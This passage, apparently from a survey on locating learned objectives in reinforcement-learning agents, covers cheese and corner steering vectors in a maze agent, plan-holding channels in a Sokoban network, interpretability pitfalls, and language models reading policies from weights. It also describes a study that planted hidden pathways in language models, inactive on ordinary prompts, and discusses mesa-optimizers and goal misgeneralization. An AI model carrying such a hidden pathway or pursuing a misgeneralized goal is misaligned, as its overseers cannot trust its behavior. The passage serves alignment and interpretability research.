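Mini and colleagues also built steering vectors by subtracting the activations for one picture from those for another. Let h(m, c, x) be the activations at the same layer for maze m with the cheese at c and the mouse at x, and let x₀ be the mouse's starting square. The *cheese vector* is

v_cheese = h(m, c, x₀) − h(m, no cheese, x₀)

Researchers compute it once per maze and add it, multiplied by a strength α, wherever the mouse goes:

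h′(m, c, x) = h(m, c, x) + α · v_cheese

With α = −1, the result at the starting square is trivial because the subtraction leaves exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. At other squares, the mouse's position changes the activations, so the terms no longer cancel. Subtracting the vector still greatly reduced the probability of heading for the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The March 2023 post reports that random numbers of similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the effect wasn't simply due to disturbing the network. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place.

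The idea for a second vector came from an observation by Peli Grietzer, a member of the team. The mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when a path led all the way into the corner. The team therefore made an altered maze m′ by opening such a path, left the cheese alone, and took the difference:

v_corner = h(m′, c, x₀) − h(m, c, x₀)

The formula in the paper's main text has the mazes in the opposite order, but the order used here appears in its appendix and in a separate post by Turner, who led the project. Adding v_corner to the activations for the original maze made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, including in mazes where it had previously stopped short. In one maze, Turner found that adding the vector at half strength had a minor effect, five times the strength did little more than full strength, and twenty times made the moves senseless. Subtracting the cheese vector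 while adding the corner vector produced both effects.

### Why each vector worked in only one direction

| | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese vector | Little effect | Mouse less likely to head for the cheese |
| Corner vector | Mouse more likely to head for the corner | Little effect |

If v_cheese represented how strongly the mouse pursues cheese, adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more. Grietzer suggested that it instead affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Suppose the network has a signal s that is 1 when cheese is visible and 0 when it isn't, and later layers respond to s only up to a maximum of 1. When cheese is visible, subtracting 1 gives s = 0, as if the cheese weren't there. Adding 1 gives s = 2, but the later layers respond just as they do to s = 1.

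This would explain why the vector transfers only between mazes with cheese in nearly the same place, and why subtracting it often produces the same moves as removing the cheese from the picture. The explanation is incomplete, because the two interventions produced different moves in a few mazes.

Turner had no explanation for the corner vector's asymmetry, but a similar explanation may work. The vector is the change in activations from opening a path to the corner. The original maze has no such path, so subtracting the vector there would remove something already absent. If this is right, subtraction should work in the altered maze m′. It must work at the starting square, because h(m′, c, x₀) − v_corner = h(m, c, x₀), so the informative test would be whether subtraction also makes the corner less attractive from other squares.

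On this account, neither vector changes the mouse's goal. One hides the cheese and the other adds a corridor, and an experimenter could produce both effects by editing the image. A commenter on the March 2023 post proposed a way to find the layer where the network stops interpreting the image and begins planning its moves. Subtracting the cheese from the pixels erases it, and the same subtraction should keep working in deeper layers until it reaches that one.

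Probes would be less useful for finding that layer, because information about the cheese remains readable long after the network first detects it. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) trained linear probes on a different kind of network that plays the same maze game. Using the output of any main block, early or late, the probes predicted whether cheese was on a particular square with about 99% accuracy.

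### A belief about the cheese or a motivation to reach it

The March 2023 post treats channel 55 as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter asked why the channel wasn't simply the network's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief should change when the cheese moves.

One of the researchers replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as changing its cheese-seeking motivation. By "motivation", he meant the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse toward a target, which follows the cheese if there is any. He added that any motivation must ultimately be made up of operations that don't look like motivations on their own. The team's other reason was that several channels track the cheese but seem to encourage pursuit under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 42 had a different effect from editing channel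 55 and seemed to work only in certain parts of the maze.

In the reply, "motivation" is broad enough to include the belief, which is reasonable but doesn't answer the commenter's question. Channel 55 may be an input to cheese-seeking without being what makes the mouse seek cheese, since a mouse that avoided cheese would need the same input.

Some results favor the narrower description of channel 55 as a belief. When Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of the cheese-tracking channels with those from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went to that location. When the replacements came from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the mouse usually ignored the location and went to the top right. It tends to treat real cheese the same way. If the activations worked as a command to go to a square, their effect wouldn't obviously depend on the square's distance from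 the corner. This evidence is modest, since the mouse may be worse at navigating to places it rarely visited in training.

The maze game itself makes the question hard to settle. The mouse has only one known use for the cheese's location, so "the cheese is here" and "go here" lead to the same moves. To separate them, someone could train a mouse for which cheese is sometimes bad. In mazes with a green border, cheese would give a reward of 1, and in mazes with a red border it would give a penalty of 1. Every maze would also have an exit with a small reward, so that the mouse always had somewhere to go. The researcher would then find the cheese-tracking channels and write a false location X into them:

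| What the edit changes | Green border | Red border |
|---|---|---|
| The belief about where the cheese is | Mouse heads for X | Mouse avoids X |
| A motivation to reach X | Mouse heads for X | Mouse heads for X |

The researcher could also look for an edit that makes the mouse avoid real cheese in a green maze while probes in later layers still decode the cheese's true location. This would suggest a change in motivation, but the edit might instead have changed the mouse's belief about the border's color. To check, she would need another behavior that depends on the color, such as trying a door that opens only in red mazes.

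The distinction also matters for control. The commenter argued that editing beliefs would be an unreliable way to direct a more capable agent, because it is hard to predict how a false belief will affect a complicated plan. The researcher agreed, and said he was more interested in how networks come to have motivations than in controlling them with such edits.

### An agent with several targets

In Heist, another game from the Procgen collection that supplied the maze, an agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. To extend the maze study, researchers trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers on this game and examined how an agent chooses between targets. They found channels that responded to all four objects at different strengths, rather than a separate set for each target of the kind that tracked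 the cheese in the maze.

They then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. It went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time. When they subtracted 5.8, it went for the red key 52% of the time. The agent still navigated competently, although it collected nothing more often when the edits were most extreme. Steering vectors for particular objects, built using Mini and colleagues' method, worked much less well.

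The agent picks a different object while every object stays where it was, which seems closer to changing a goal than anything in the cheese experiments. But the researchers' explanation is closer to a change of belief. In normal play, regions with something left to collect have strongly negative activations, which rise toward zero as the agent collects things. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a run. Adding a positive number makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. An agent with an unchanged objective and a false belief about its progress would make the same choice. This explanation doesn't account for why subtracting leads to the red key, and the researchers are unsure of the reason.

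A more targeted edit, setting the activations for three of the four arms to zero, sent the agent down the remaining arm every time, even though nothing blocked the others. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of an arm, whichever object was there. These activations therefore seem to mark places worth visiting rather than kinds of object. Zero is also within their normal range, unlike most of the values the researchers needed when they edited channels one at a time. Most of the results come from one network at one stage of training.

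### Cheese and corner in new mazes

The maze study is the best-known attempt to find an agent's goal inside its network, but its two objectives were behaviorally equivalent only in training. Before looking for channels, Mini and colleagues had already separated the two by moving the cheese. Their study therefore doesn't show whether researchers can use internal evidence to choose between objectives that produce the same behavior in every maze.

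For the network they studied, the objectives were only approximately equivalent, even in training. As one of the researchers pointed out in the discussion of the March 2023 post, a mouse that went to the top-right 5 × 5 area and stopped would often miss the cheese. The objective "go to the top-right area, then to any cheese nearby" fits the training behavior better. Only the network with n = 1 had its cheese in the exact corner every time. According to Turner, that network never goes out of its way for cheese, so the cheese vector has no cheese-seeking to suppress. The vector worked on nearly all the others, although the result for n = 2 was unclear because that network rarely heads for cheese.

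An internal signal can fit more than one description in training. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a later analysis of the n = 5 network, examined the last convolutional layer, where high activations in channel 73 push the mouse to the right. When the mouse was at a decision square and the channel was highly active, the cheese path led right in 98% of cases in mazes with cheese in the training area. With cheese elsewhere, the cheese path led right in only 33% of such cases and the corner path in 67%, but the mouse still went right 98% of the time.

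The label "right, toward the cheese" fits channel 73 in the training mazes but is wrong for most of the other mazes, so the training mazes alone could not have shown the error. The same analysis found that channel 121 has the same role for "up" as channel 73 has for "right". Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found cheese in the bottom-right corner from 40% to 52%.

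Behavioral tests can be much more extensive than moving one piece of cheese, still without looking inside the network. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross. For an agent that has seen no other objects, "reach red things" and "reach crosses" are equivalent. They then tested agents with more than 100 different training histories on 276 pairs of objects, recording which object each agent reached first. For each agent, they fitted a score to each object, and these scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color.

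Researchers could test internal evidence more fairly with the 15 networks from the original maze experiments. One group could examine the networks using only mazes with cheese in the training area, and predict how often each would go to the cheese when it was placed elsewhere. Another group could then run the networks in those mazes. Turner recorded a prediction before trying the cheese vector on the other networks, but he predicted whether the vector would work, not where the mouse would go without it.

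### What an edited network can show about the original

Setting channel 55 by hand gives the mouse a policy that training never produced, so its moves under the edit don't show how the original agent behaves. They can still be evidence about the original network, because the later layers are unchanged and the edit shows how they respond to different activations.

Such evidence could in principle favor one objective over another even where no environment would. In the corridor with squares A, B and G, the reward R₁ and its shaped version R₂ lead to the same moves. Suppose an agent chooses each move by adding the immediate reward to 0.9 times a stored value for the next square. It stores 9 for A under both rewards, and for B it stores 10 under R₁ and 6 under R₂. A researcher overwrites the value for B with 6 and puts the agent at A:

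| Agent's reward | Step right | Walk into the wall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | Wall |
| R₂ | 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | Right |

The two objectives are equivalent over all behavior of the unedited agent but not over its behavior under this edit, so a claim of equivalence should specify whether it includes edits. The experiment also shows that the agent uses the number. But the researcher must already know that the number is the value of B and that the agent adds rewards to it. If the network stores only advantages, it has no such number to overwrite.

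The edit must also leave the network working as usual. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that edits can easily produce activations that never occur naturally. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a circle of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but patching the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from the center. They also found unnatural activations in real networks after three popular kinds of edit, including one that adds an average difference between two sets of activations, much as a steering vector does.

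Such activations can be harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part. They can also trigger a computation that the network never normally performs, and that computation may produce the behavior the researcher expected. Grant and colleagues emphasize that the harm depends on the claim. Whether channel 55 ever naturally takes the value +5.5 doesn't matter for the claim that setting it to that value redirects the mouse, but it does matter for the claim that the mouse normally uses the channel to find cheese. Replacing channel values with those from another maze is safer evidence for the second claim, because every channel then has values it takes in some real maze. But the other 117 channels still come from the original maze, so the combination may be new to the network.

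Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well researchers can detect this problem. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could be activated by an edit. They then switched the pathways off to find which successful edits had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", a large distance from the nearest natural activations was a worse-than-chance indicator of these misleading successes in every model.

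Their test limits later parts of the network to the values seen in normal runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. It worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units outside their normal range. For one kind of optimized edit in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task. The problem may therefore be rare for simple edits, but nobody has a dependable way to rule it out. For the mouse, the test would limit the later layers to the values they take when real cheese is at the target.

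A failed edit is also hard to interpret. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) examined a 5-million-parameter transformer trained on Craftax, a game of gathering resources and fighting monsters. Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted its likely goals accurately, but so did probes on the raw observations, and steering with the activation probes' directions didn't change what the agent pursued. The post concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals, but it might represent them in a form that these probes missed.

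A different edit to the same agent succeeded. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for hunting cows, and transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to match the fine-tuned copies. This shows that changing a few weights can give an agent a different goal, but not that the original agent had that goal in any form, because the transplanted weights came from training on the new reward.

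Steering vectors can likewise create preferences that training didn't. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, trained a small network to reach a goal by either of two routes, with no reward for preferring one. It took the top route 43% of the time. With their first steering vector, built from the average difference between activations on the two routes, it did so 41% of the time. The network receives the same observation at the fork whichever way it is about to go, so its activations there are identical and add nothing to the vector. The vector contained only differences between squares the agent reached after choosing. The cheese vector avoids this problem because it is computed from activations on two different pictures.

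Their alternative works backward from the actions:

v = E[(Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ₕ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here ∇ₕ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction of change in the activations h that makes the chosen action more likely, Gₜ is the return that followed under the new objective, and b(sₜ) is a baseline such as the average return from that state. Adding the vector raised the share of runs that took the top route to 82%. Since the method finds whatever direction makes the rewarded actions more likely, its success isn't evidence that the network already represented a preference between the routes.

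This kind of steering can't distinguish R₁ from R₂. Shaping lowers Gₜ and b(sₜ) in the formula by the same amount, so their difference doesn't change. A steering vector built to promote R₁ would therefore be identical to one built to promote R₂.

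## Circuits in agents that plan

Steering and patching can show that particular activations affect an agent's next move, but not how the network computes or uses those activations. A circuit traced from the input image to the chosen move would show both. Some of the most detailed attempts to find such a circuit have been in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

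In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The levels in this research have four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 area to move in. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make the level impossible to solve.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a network that plays Sokoban well. It is recurrent, meaning it carries some of its activations, called its *hidden state*, from one move to the next. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the grid, so researchers can lay a channel over the level like a map. Each pass through all three layers is called a *tick*, and the network runs three ticks before each move.

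DRC agents learn by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game's rules or a search procedure, so any planning they do must be learned from reward alone. They seem to plan, since they solve more levels when they get extra ticks before having to move. But many learned rules of thumb might produce the same improvement.

### Reading and editing the agent's plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a DRC agent to test whether it plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

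They began by training linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible labels were up, down, left, right and never, and the correct ones came from what the agent did in the rest of the level. Each probe's only input was the 32 activations that one layer held for that square. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw observation of the same square. Adding the surrounding squares to the input barely helped, so the network must store its prediction about a square at the matching place in its own grid. A probe can't compute a route across the level from one square's activations, so these probes probably didn't do the planning themselves.

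When Bush and colleagues decoded every square at once, the results formed arrows that usually joined boxes to targets. The arrows grew gradually, forward from boxes and backward from targets, along several routes at once. In some levels, an obvious but blocked route appeared first, and a longer one that worked then replaced it. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mostly of such examples. To measure how the plans improved, the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over 1,000 runs, the decoded plans matched the agent's later behavior better as the ticks passed.

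They then edited the plans. A probe has a vector w for each of its answers, and adding that vector to the activations g at a square should make the network treat the square accordingly:

g′ = g + w

The researchers built levels where the agent had a short route and a long one, and normally took the short one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In one set of levels, the agent walked along these routes to reach the boxes, and in the other it pushed a box along them to a target. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

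| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer walk, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Longer walk, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Longer push, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Longer push, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely. For longer walks at layer 3, the standard deviation across five random vectors was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one must have worked fairly often. Any large disturbance on the short route may be enough to break the plan there, leaving only the long route. The edits to pushes at layer 3 give the cleanest comparison, with 80.6% against 4.1% for the random vectors.

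These edits changed the agent's route, but in every successful run the boxes still ended up on the targets. The decoded arrows therefore seem to describe how the agent will get the boxes there, and whatever makes the targets the destination must lie elsewhere in the network.

### Channels that hold the plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies another DRC network, trained for 2 billion steps. The researchers inspected all 96 of its channels and found that they could read the plan without probes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. The researchers call such channels *path channels*. Of the 96 channels, 20 encode future pushes of boxes, 10 encode the agent's own future steps, and 29 combine several directions. Eight more mark the positions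 of targets, boxes or the agent, and another eight pick out the next move. The researchers could not interpret the remaining 21.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the earlier push is over.

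If the path channels store the plan, the agent should suffer when it can't remember what was in them. At each step, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from before, but let the network recompute those channels from current information:

| Channels erased | Number of channels | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| A random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
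| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The middle row rules out the simple explanation that erasing more channels does more damage. The other channels include those that choose the next move, so they matter despite the small drop in the last row. The network can recompute them at every step, so it loses little when their earlier contents are erased.

The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take, and tested this on 10,000 moves:

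| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, pooled over the grid | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Directions from a probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Directions from a probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the researchers also included moves when it was, which helps explain the 53.2%. The probes, which came from an earlier study of the same network, scored lower. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the weight the probes put on channels that only correlate with the plan.

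### How the network builds a plan

Because single channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues could read part of the planning procedure from the weights between channels. These weights are small filters that compute a channel's new value at each square from the old values at nearby squares.

In an idealized example, a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and the target is square 5, so the agent has to push right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. Filters that respond to the picture first activate the "box right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, beside the target. Another filter then copies activation forward from square 1 to square 2, and a mirror-image filter copies it backward from square 4 to square 3, which completes the plan. Similar filters pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn a corner. They are weaker than the filters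 for going straight, so a route normally turns only when it can't continue straight.

Walls and targets stop a route from growing by adding negative values to the path channels. If a route runs into a wall, the same filters that extended the route carry the negative value back along it. This erases the route and allows another to grow. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues found moments when part of a plan was fading next to a square with a negative value, and made that value positive. The plan stopped fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They note that negative values in the short-term channels also have other uses.

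One of those uses is competition between routes. When two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, each direction's short-term channels suppress the other's, and only the stronger direction stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within a couple of steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

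Knowing how the filters work also helped the researchers improve the agent. On grids much larger than those in training, plans faded before they reached their destination. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the agent solve one 40 × 40 level that it had failed.

The researchers found the same kinds of channels and filters in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. But their account doesn't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why a small, apparently irrelevant change to a level sometimes leads to a different plan.

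### What the circuit suggests about the objective

The agent's network contains filters that start routes at targets, extend them backward until they meet a box, and drop those that hit walls. A long enough list of habits, such as "push right when there is a wall above", could produce the same moves without any aim. But a network that only followed habits would be very unlikely to contain these filters, whereas one that aims to get boxes onto targets could well have them. The likelihood ratio therefore strongly favors "boxes on targets" over the list of habits.

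The circuit is less informative about what counts as a target. Every target in the network's input images is a red pixel, so "put boxes on targets" and "put boxes on red squares" are behaviorally equivalent over all its training levels. A researcher could still use the weights that respond to the image to calculate whether a pink or an orange square would also start a route, and then test the prediction.

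Some rewards would remain impossible to distinguish even then. The training reward was −0.1 for each step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for completing the level. A simpler reward might also charge 0.1 per step but pay 14 for completing the level and nothing for individual boxes. If there is no discount, the training reward is a shaped version of this simpler one. The potential is the number of boxes on targets, except that it must be 0 when the level ends. Each box pushed onto a target therefore adds 1 and each box pushed off subtracts 1. The final push takes the potential from 3 to 0, so it pays 14 − 3 = 11, which is exactly the 10 + 1 that the training reward gives. (With a discount, the two match only after adding a small payment at each step for every box on a target.)

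With three boxes in place and five steps to go, the expected return is 10.5 under the training reward and 13.5 under the simpler one, but the best plan is the same. The path channels show which way each box will go. They would look the same whichever reward the network had learned, so we can't use them to tell whether the learned reward counts each box or only finishing.

#### The shortest route or the first to connect

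The penalty of 0.1 per step makes shorter routes better, and the agent usually takes them. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it does so without representing length. Routes grow one square at a time, so a shorter route usually connects first and then suppresses the others. "Take the shortest route" and "take the first route that connects" therefore predict the same moves in most levels.

To separate the objectives, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's starting hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. Both routes connected, and the agent took the longer one, which arrived with higher activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the agent took the shorter one. The researchers conclude that the network really values finding a valid plan quickly.

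Of the experiments on trained agents described so far, this one comes closest to using internal evidence to choose between objectives that ordinary behavior rarely separates. However, it used a single specially built level and a hidden state that the network might never reach by itself. The conclusion also depends on what it means to value short routes. Breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, explores all squares one step away, then all squares two steps away, and so on. It can return the shortest path without comparing two lengths, and giving one path a head start could fool it in the same way. Most people would still say that its purpose is to find the shortest path.

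#### The value output

The DRC network also has a critic. Taufeeque and colleagues conjecture that it probably counts the active squares in the path channels, which would indicate how many steps remain. None of Bush and colleagues' three kinds of evidence involves the critic. The critic's estimate doesn't feed back into the hidden state or affect the agent's moves, so, as with the critic in the coin game, it can't show what the agent pursues.

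Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as proof that agents can be mesa-optimizers, the learned planners that Hubinger and colleagues described. The network does search, since it extends several routes, prunes some and selects among the rest. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective that the search uses to score its options, and the network fits this requirement less well. In the published circuit, the preference for boxes on targets is spread over the filters that start routes at targets, the negative values at walls and the competition between directions, and no part evaluates the result of a finished plan.

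### Several circuits for one network

Another team might examine the same network and find a different circuit that passes the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often this can happen in networks small enough for them to check nearly every possible explanation.

One of these networks had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking for "either input, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these methods have different intermediate steps.

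Méloux and colleagues first found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted the units in each part as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per part consistent with its activations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for activations that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when swapped between inputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

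The problem got worse in larger networks. Increasing the hidden layers from two to five units raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

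These totals overstate the practical difficulty. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations, and many of their circuits may differ only by a unit or two. Someone who wants to know an agent's objective can ignore such differences as long as every surviving explanation implies the same objective. Choosing the simplest explanation isn't a reliable solution, since they found that they couldn't single one out by simplicity.

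The ambiguity can affect objectives too, as in the Sokoban network. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the path channels as a plan, but they also suggest that the activations resemble Q-values. A high activation would mean "the agent will push this box right" if the channels encode a plan, and "pushing this box right is good" if they encode Q-values. The ablations and edits fit both descriptions. The researchers note that, unlike ordinary Q-values, the activations don't seem to fall as the remaining route gets longer, although each step carries a penalty of 0.1. This is evidence against Q-values for the training reward, but not against Q-values for a reward without a step penalty.

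#### When the translation does the work

*Causal abstraction* is a strict test of whether an algorithm describes a network. Researchers choose an *alignment map*, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables. They patch the activations for one variable, then check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

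Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under five assumptions, any algorithm that performs a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps all the information about the input, that activations at every layer can lead to any of the possible outputs, and that the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

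In practice, a sufficiently powerful map can even perform the task in place of the network. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. With such a map, an algorithm for this task reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. A powerful probe that solves mazes by itself has the same problem.

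One partial safeguard is to use linear maps, which came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model. Another is to test the map on names that weren't in its training data. A powerful map did poorly when Sutter and colleagues tested it this way, but they found no principled way to decide how complicated a map can be.

For R₁ and R₂, the two rewards in the corridor with squares A, B and G, even a very simple map causes trouble. Take again a network that adds the reward for each step to 0.9 times a stored value for the next square, and suppose it stores R₁'s numbers, a reward of 0 for stepping from A to B and a value of 10 for B. Someone could still claim that the network stores R₂'s numbers in a slightly different code, with the value of B recorded 4 too high and the reward for stepping to B recorded 3.6 too low. A researcher then changes the stored value from 10 to 6:

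| | Stored number | Read as R₁ | Read as R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for stepping from A to B | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Value of B before the edit | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Value of B after the edit | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Total for stepping right after the edit | 5.4 | 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 3.6 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.4 |

Walking into the wall totals 8.1 on either reading, so both correctly predict that the edited agent will choose the wall. The same holds for any other number the researcher writes in. A network that stored 3.6 and 6 instead would respond differently to the edit, so the two networks differ internally. But the edit can't show which of them pursues R₁ unless we assume that stored numbers can be read at face value. This linking assumption is reasonable, but no swap or edit can confirm it.

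### Reading policies from weights

Finding a circuit by hand is slow. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, could identify what a small network had been trained to do from its printed weights. Three studies from November 2026 tested the limits of this ability.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) showed the weights of four game-playing networks to GPT-6 Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. Both named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts, and both did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. Most of the useful information came from the input layer, whose weights reveal where on the board each kind of object matters, and a person can see the same thing in a simple heatmap. For three new games that the researchers invented, GPT-6 Astra worked out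 the layout but mostly missed the rules, such as what each action did, and it often named a familiar game instead.

The two models did much better on a network that plays Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Without running the network, each model translated it into a Python program that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. Both found that the network ignores the bricks. It predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. "Break the bricks" and "keep the ball in play" lead to much the same behavior in Breakout, but the weights rule out any version of "break the bricks" that involves aiming at particular ones. This network was unusually easy to read, though, because GPT-6 Astra had written its weights directly and had used only 815 of the 20,486 available, whereas ordinary training gives nearly every weight a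 nonzero value.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 ordinary trained networks for four Atari games. Claude named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, but never recognized Ms. Pac-Man. It was right in 6 of 8 attempts with reordered hidden units, which change the list of weights but not the network's function. For Pong and Breakout, Claude found the inputs that mattered most to the network, then identified them by recalling where each game stores its data in the console's memory.

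Kundu also tested networks for four simple control tasks, after padding the networks so that they all had eight inputs and four actions. This happens to be the format of a well-known task called LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. A model asked for an agent's objective may likewise give the most familiar objective for that kind of network. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model read the objective from the network, unless the objective is unusual.

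Recognizing a game is also easier than working out exactly what a policy does. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, tested the harder task on networks with 1,218 weights that play repeated two-player games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each network follows a known *state machine*, a small set of rules for choosing an action and updating a memory after each of the opponent's moves. Tit-for-tat, for example, copies the opponent's last move.

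Crayton produced the weights in three ways. *Canonical* weights come from a program that builds the network so that the machine's structure is visible. *Obfuscated* weights compute the same function, but with the hidden units reordered, rescaled and padded to hide that structure. *Trained* weights come from gradient descent. A mid-sized DeepSeek model then had to report the network's action after each of 15 histories of play, or recover the whole machine:

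| Task | Canonical | Obfuscated | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 actions correct | 21 of 21 | 13 of 15 | Not tested |
| Machine recovered (same six machines) | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

Both failures on obfuscated weights came from the same machine, and in both the model gave the right actions shifted by one position. Obfuscation therefore made almost no difference. At least for networks this small, this weakens the argument that goals can't be read from weights because too many arrangements of weights implement the same goal.

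But the model recovered policies, which behavior alone would also have revealed. Without access to the weights, Crayton's search program recovered all eight machines it was tested on after 256 queries about what each network would do. None of the tasks required finding the payoffs that would make a policy the best one, and the same policy can be best for many different payoffs. Against an opponent who always cooperates, "always defect" is the best policy if the payoff is 0.6 for defecting and 0.5 for cooperating, and also if the payoffs are 1 and 0. The same network could play that policy in both games, so a perfect reading of its weights would give the same machine each time.

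## What planting an objective fixes inside a network

Researchers need networks with a planted objective to test whether a method can recover an objective, and not only a policy like those in Crayton's networks. The researchers know which objective they meant to plant, but what the network ends up with depends on how they planted it.

A recovered objective can agree with a planted one in two ways. *Behavioral correspondence* means that both imply the same behavior, which researchers can check using the two reward functions and a description of the environment. *Representational correspondence* means that the recovered objective matches what the network encodes and uses. Checking this requires independent knowledge of the network's internals, which the training reward doesn't provide. Hubinger and colleagues note that programmers don't directly specify a learned planner's objective, and that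 training may not produce such a planner.

### Training on a chosen reward

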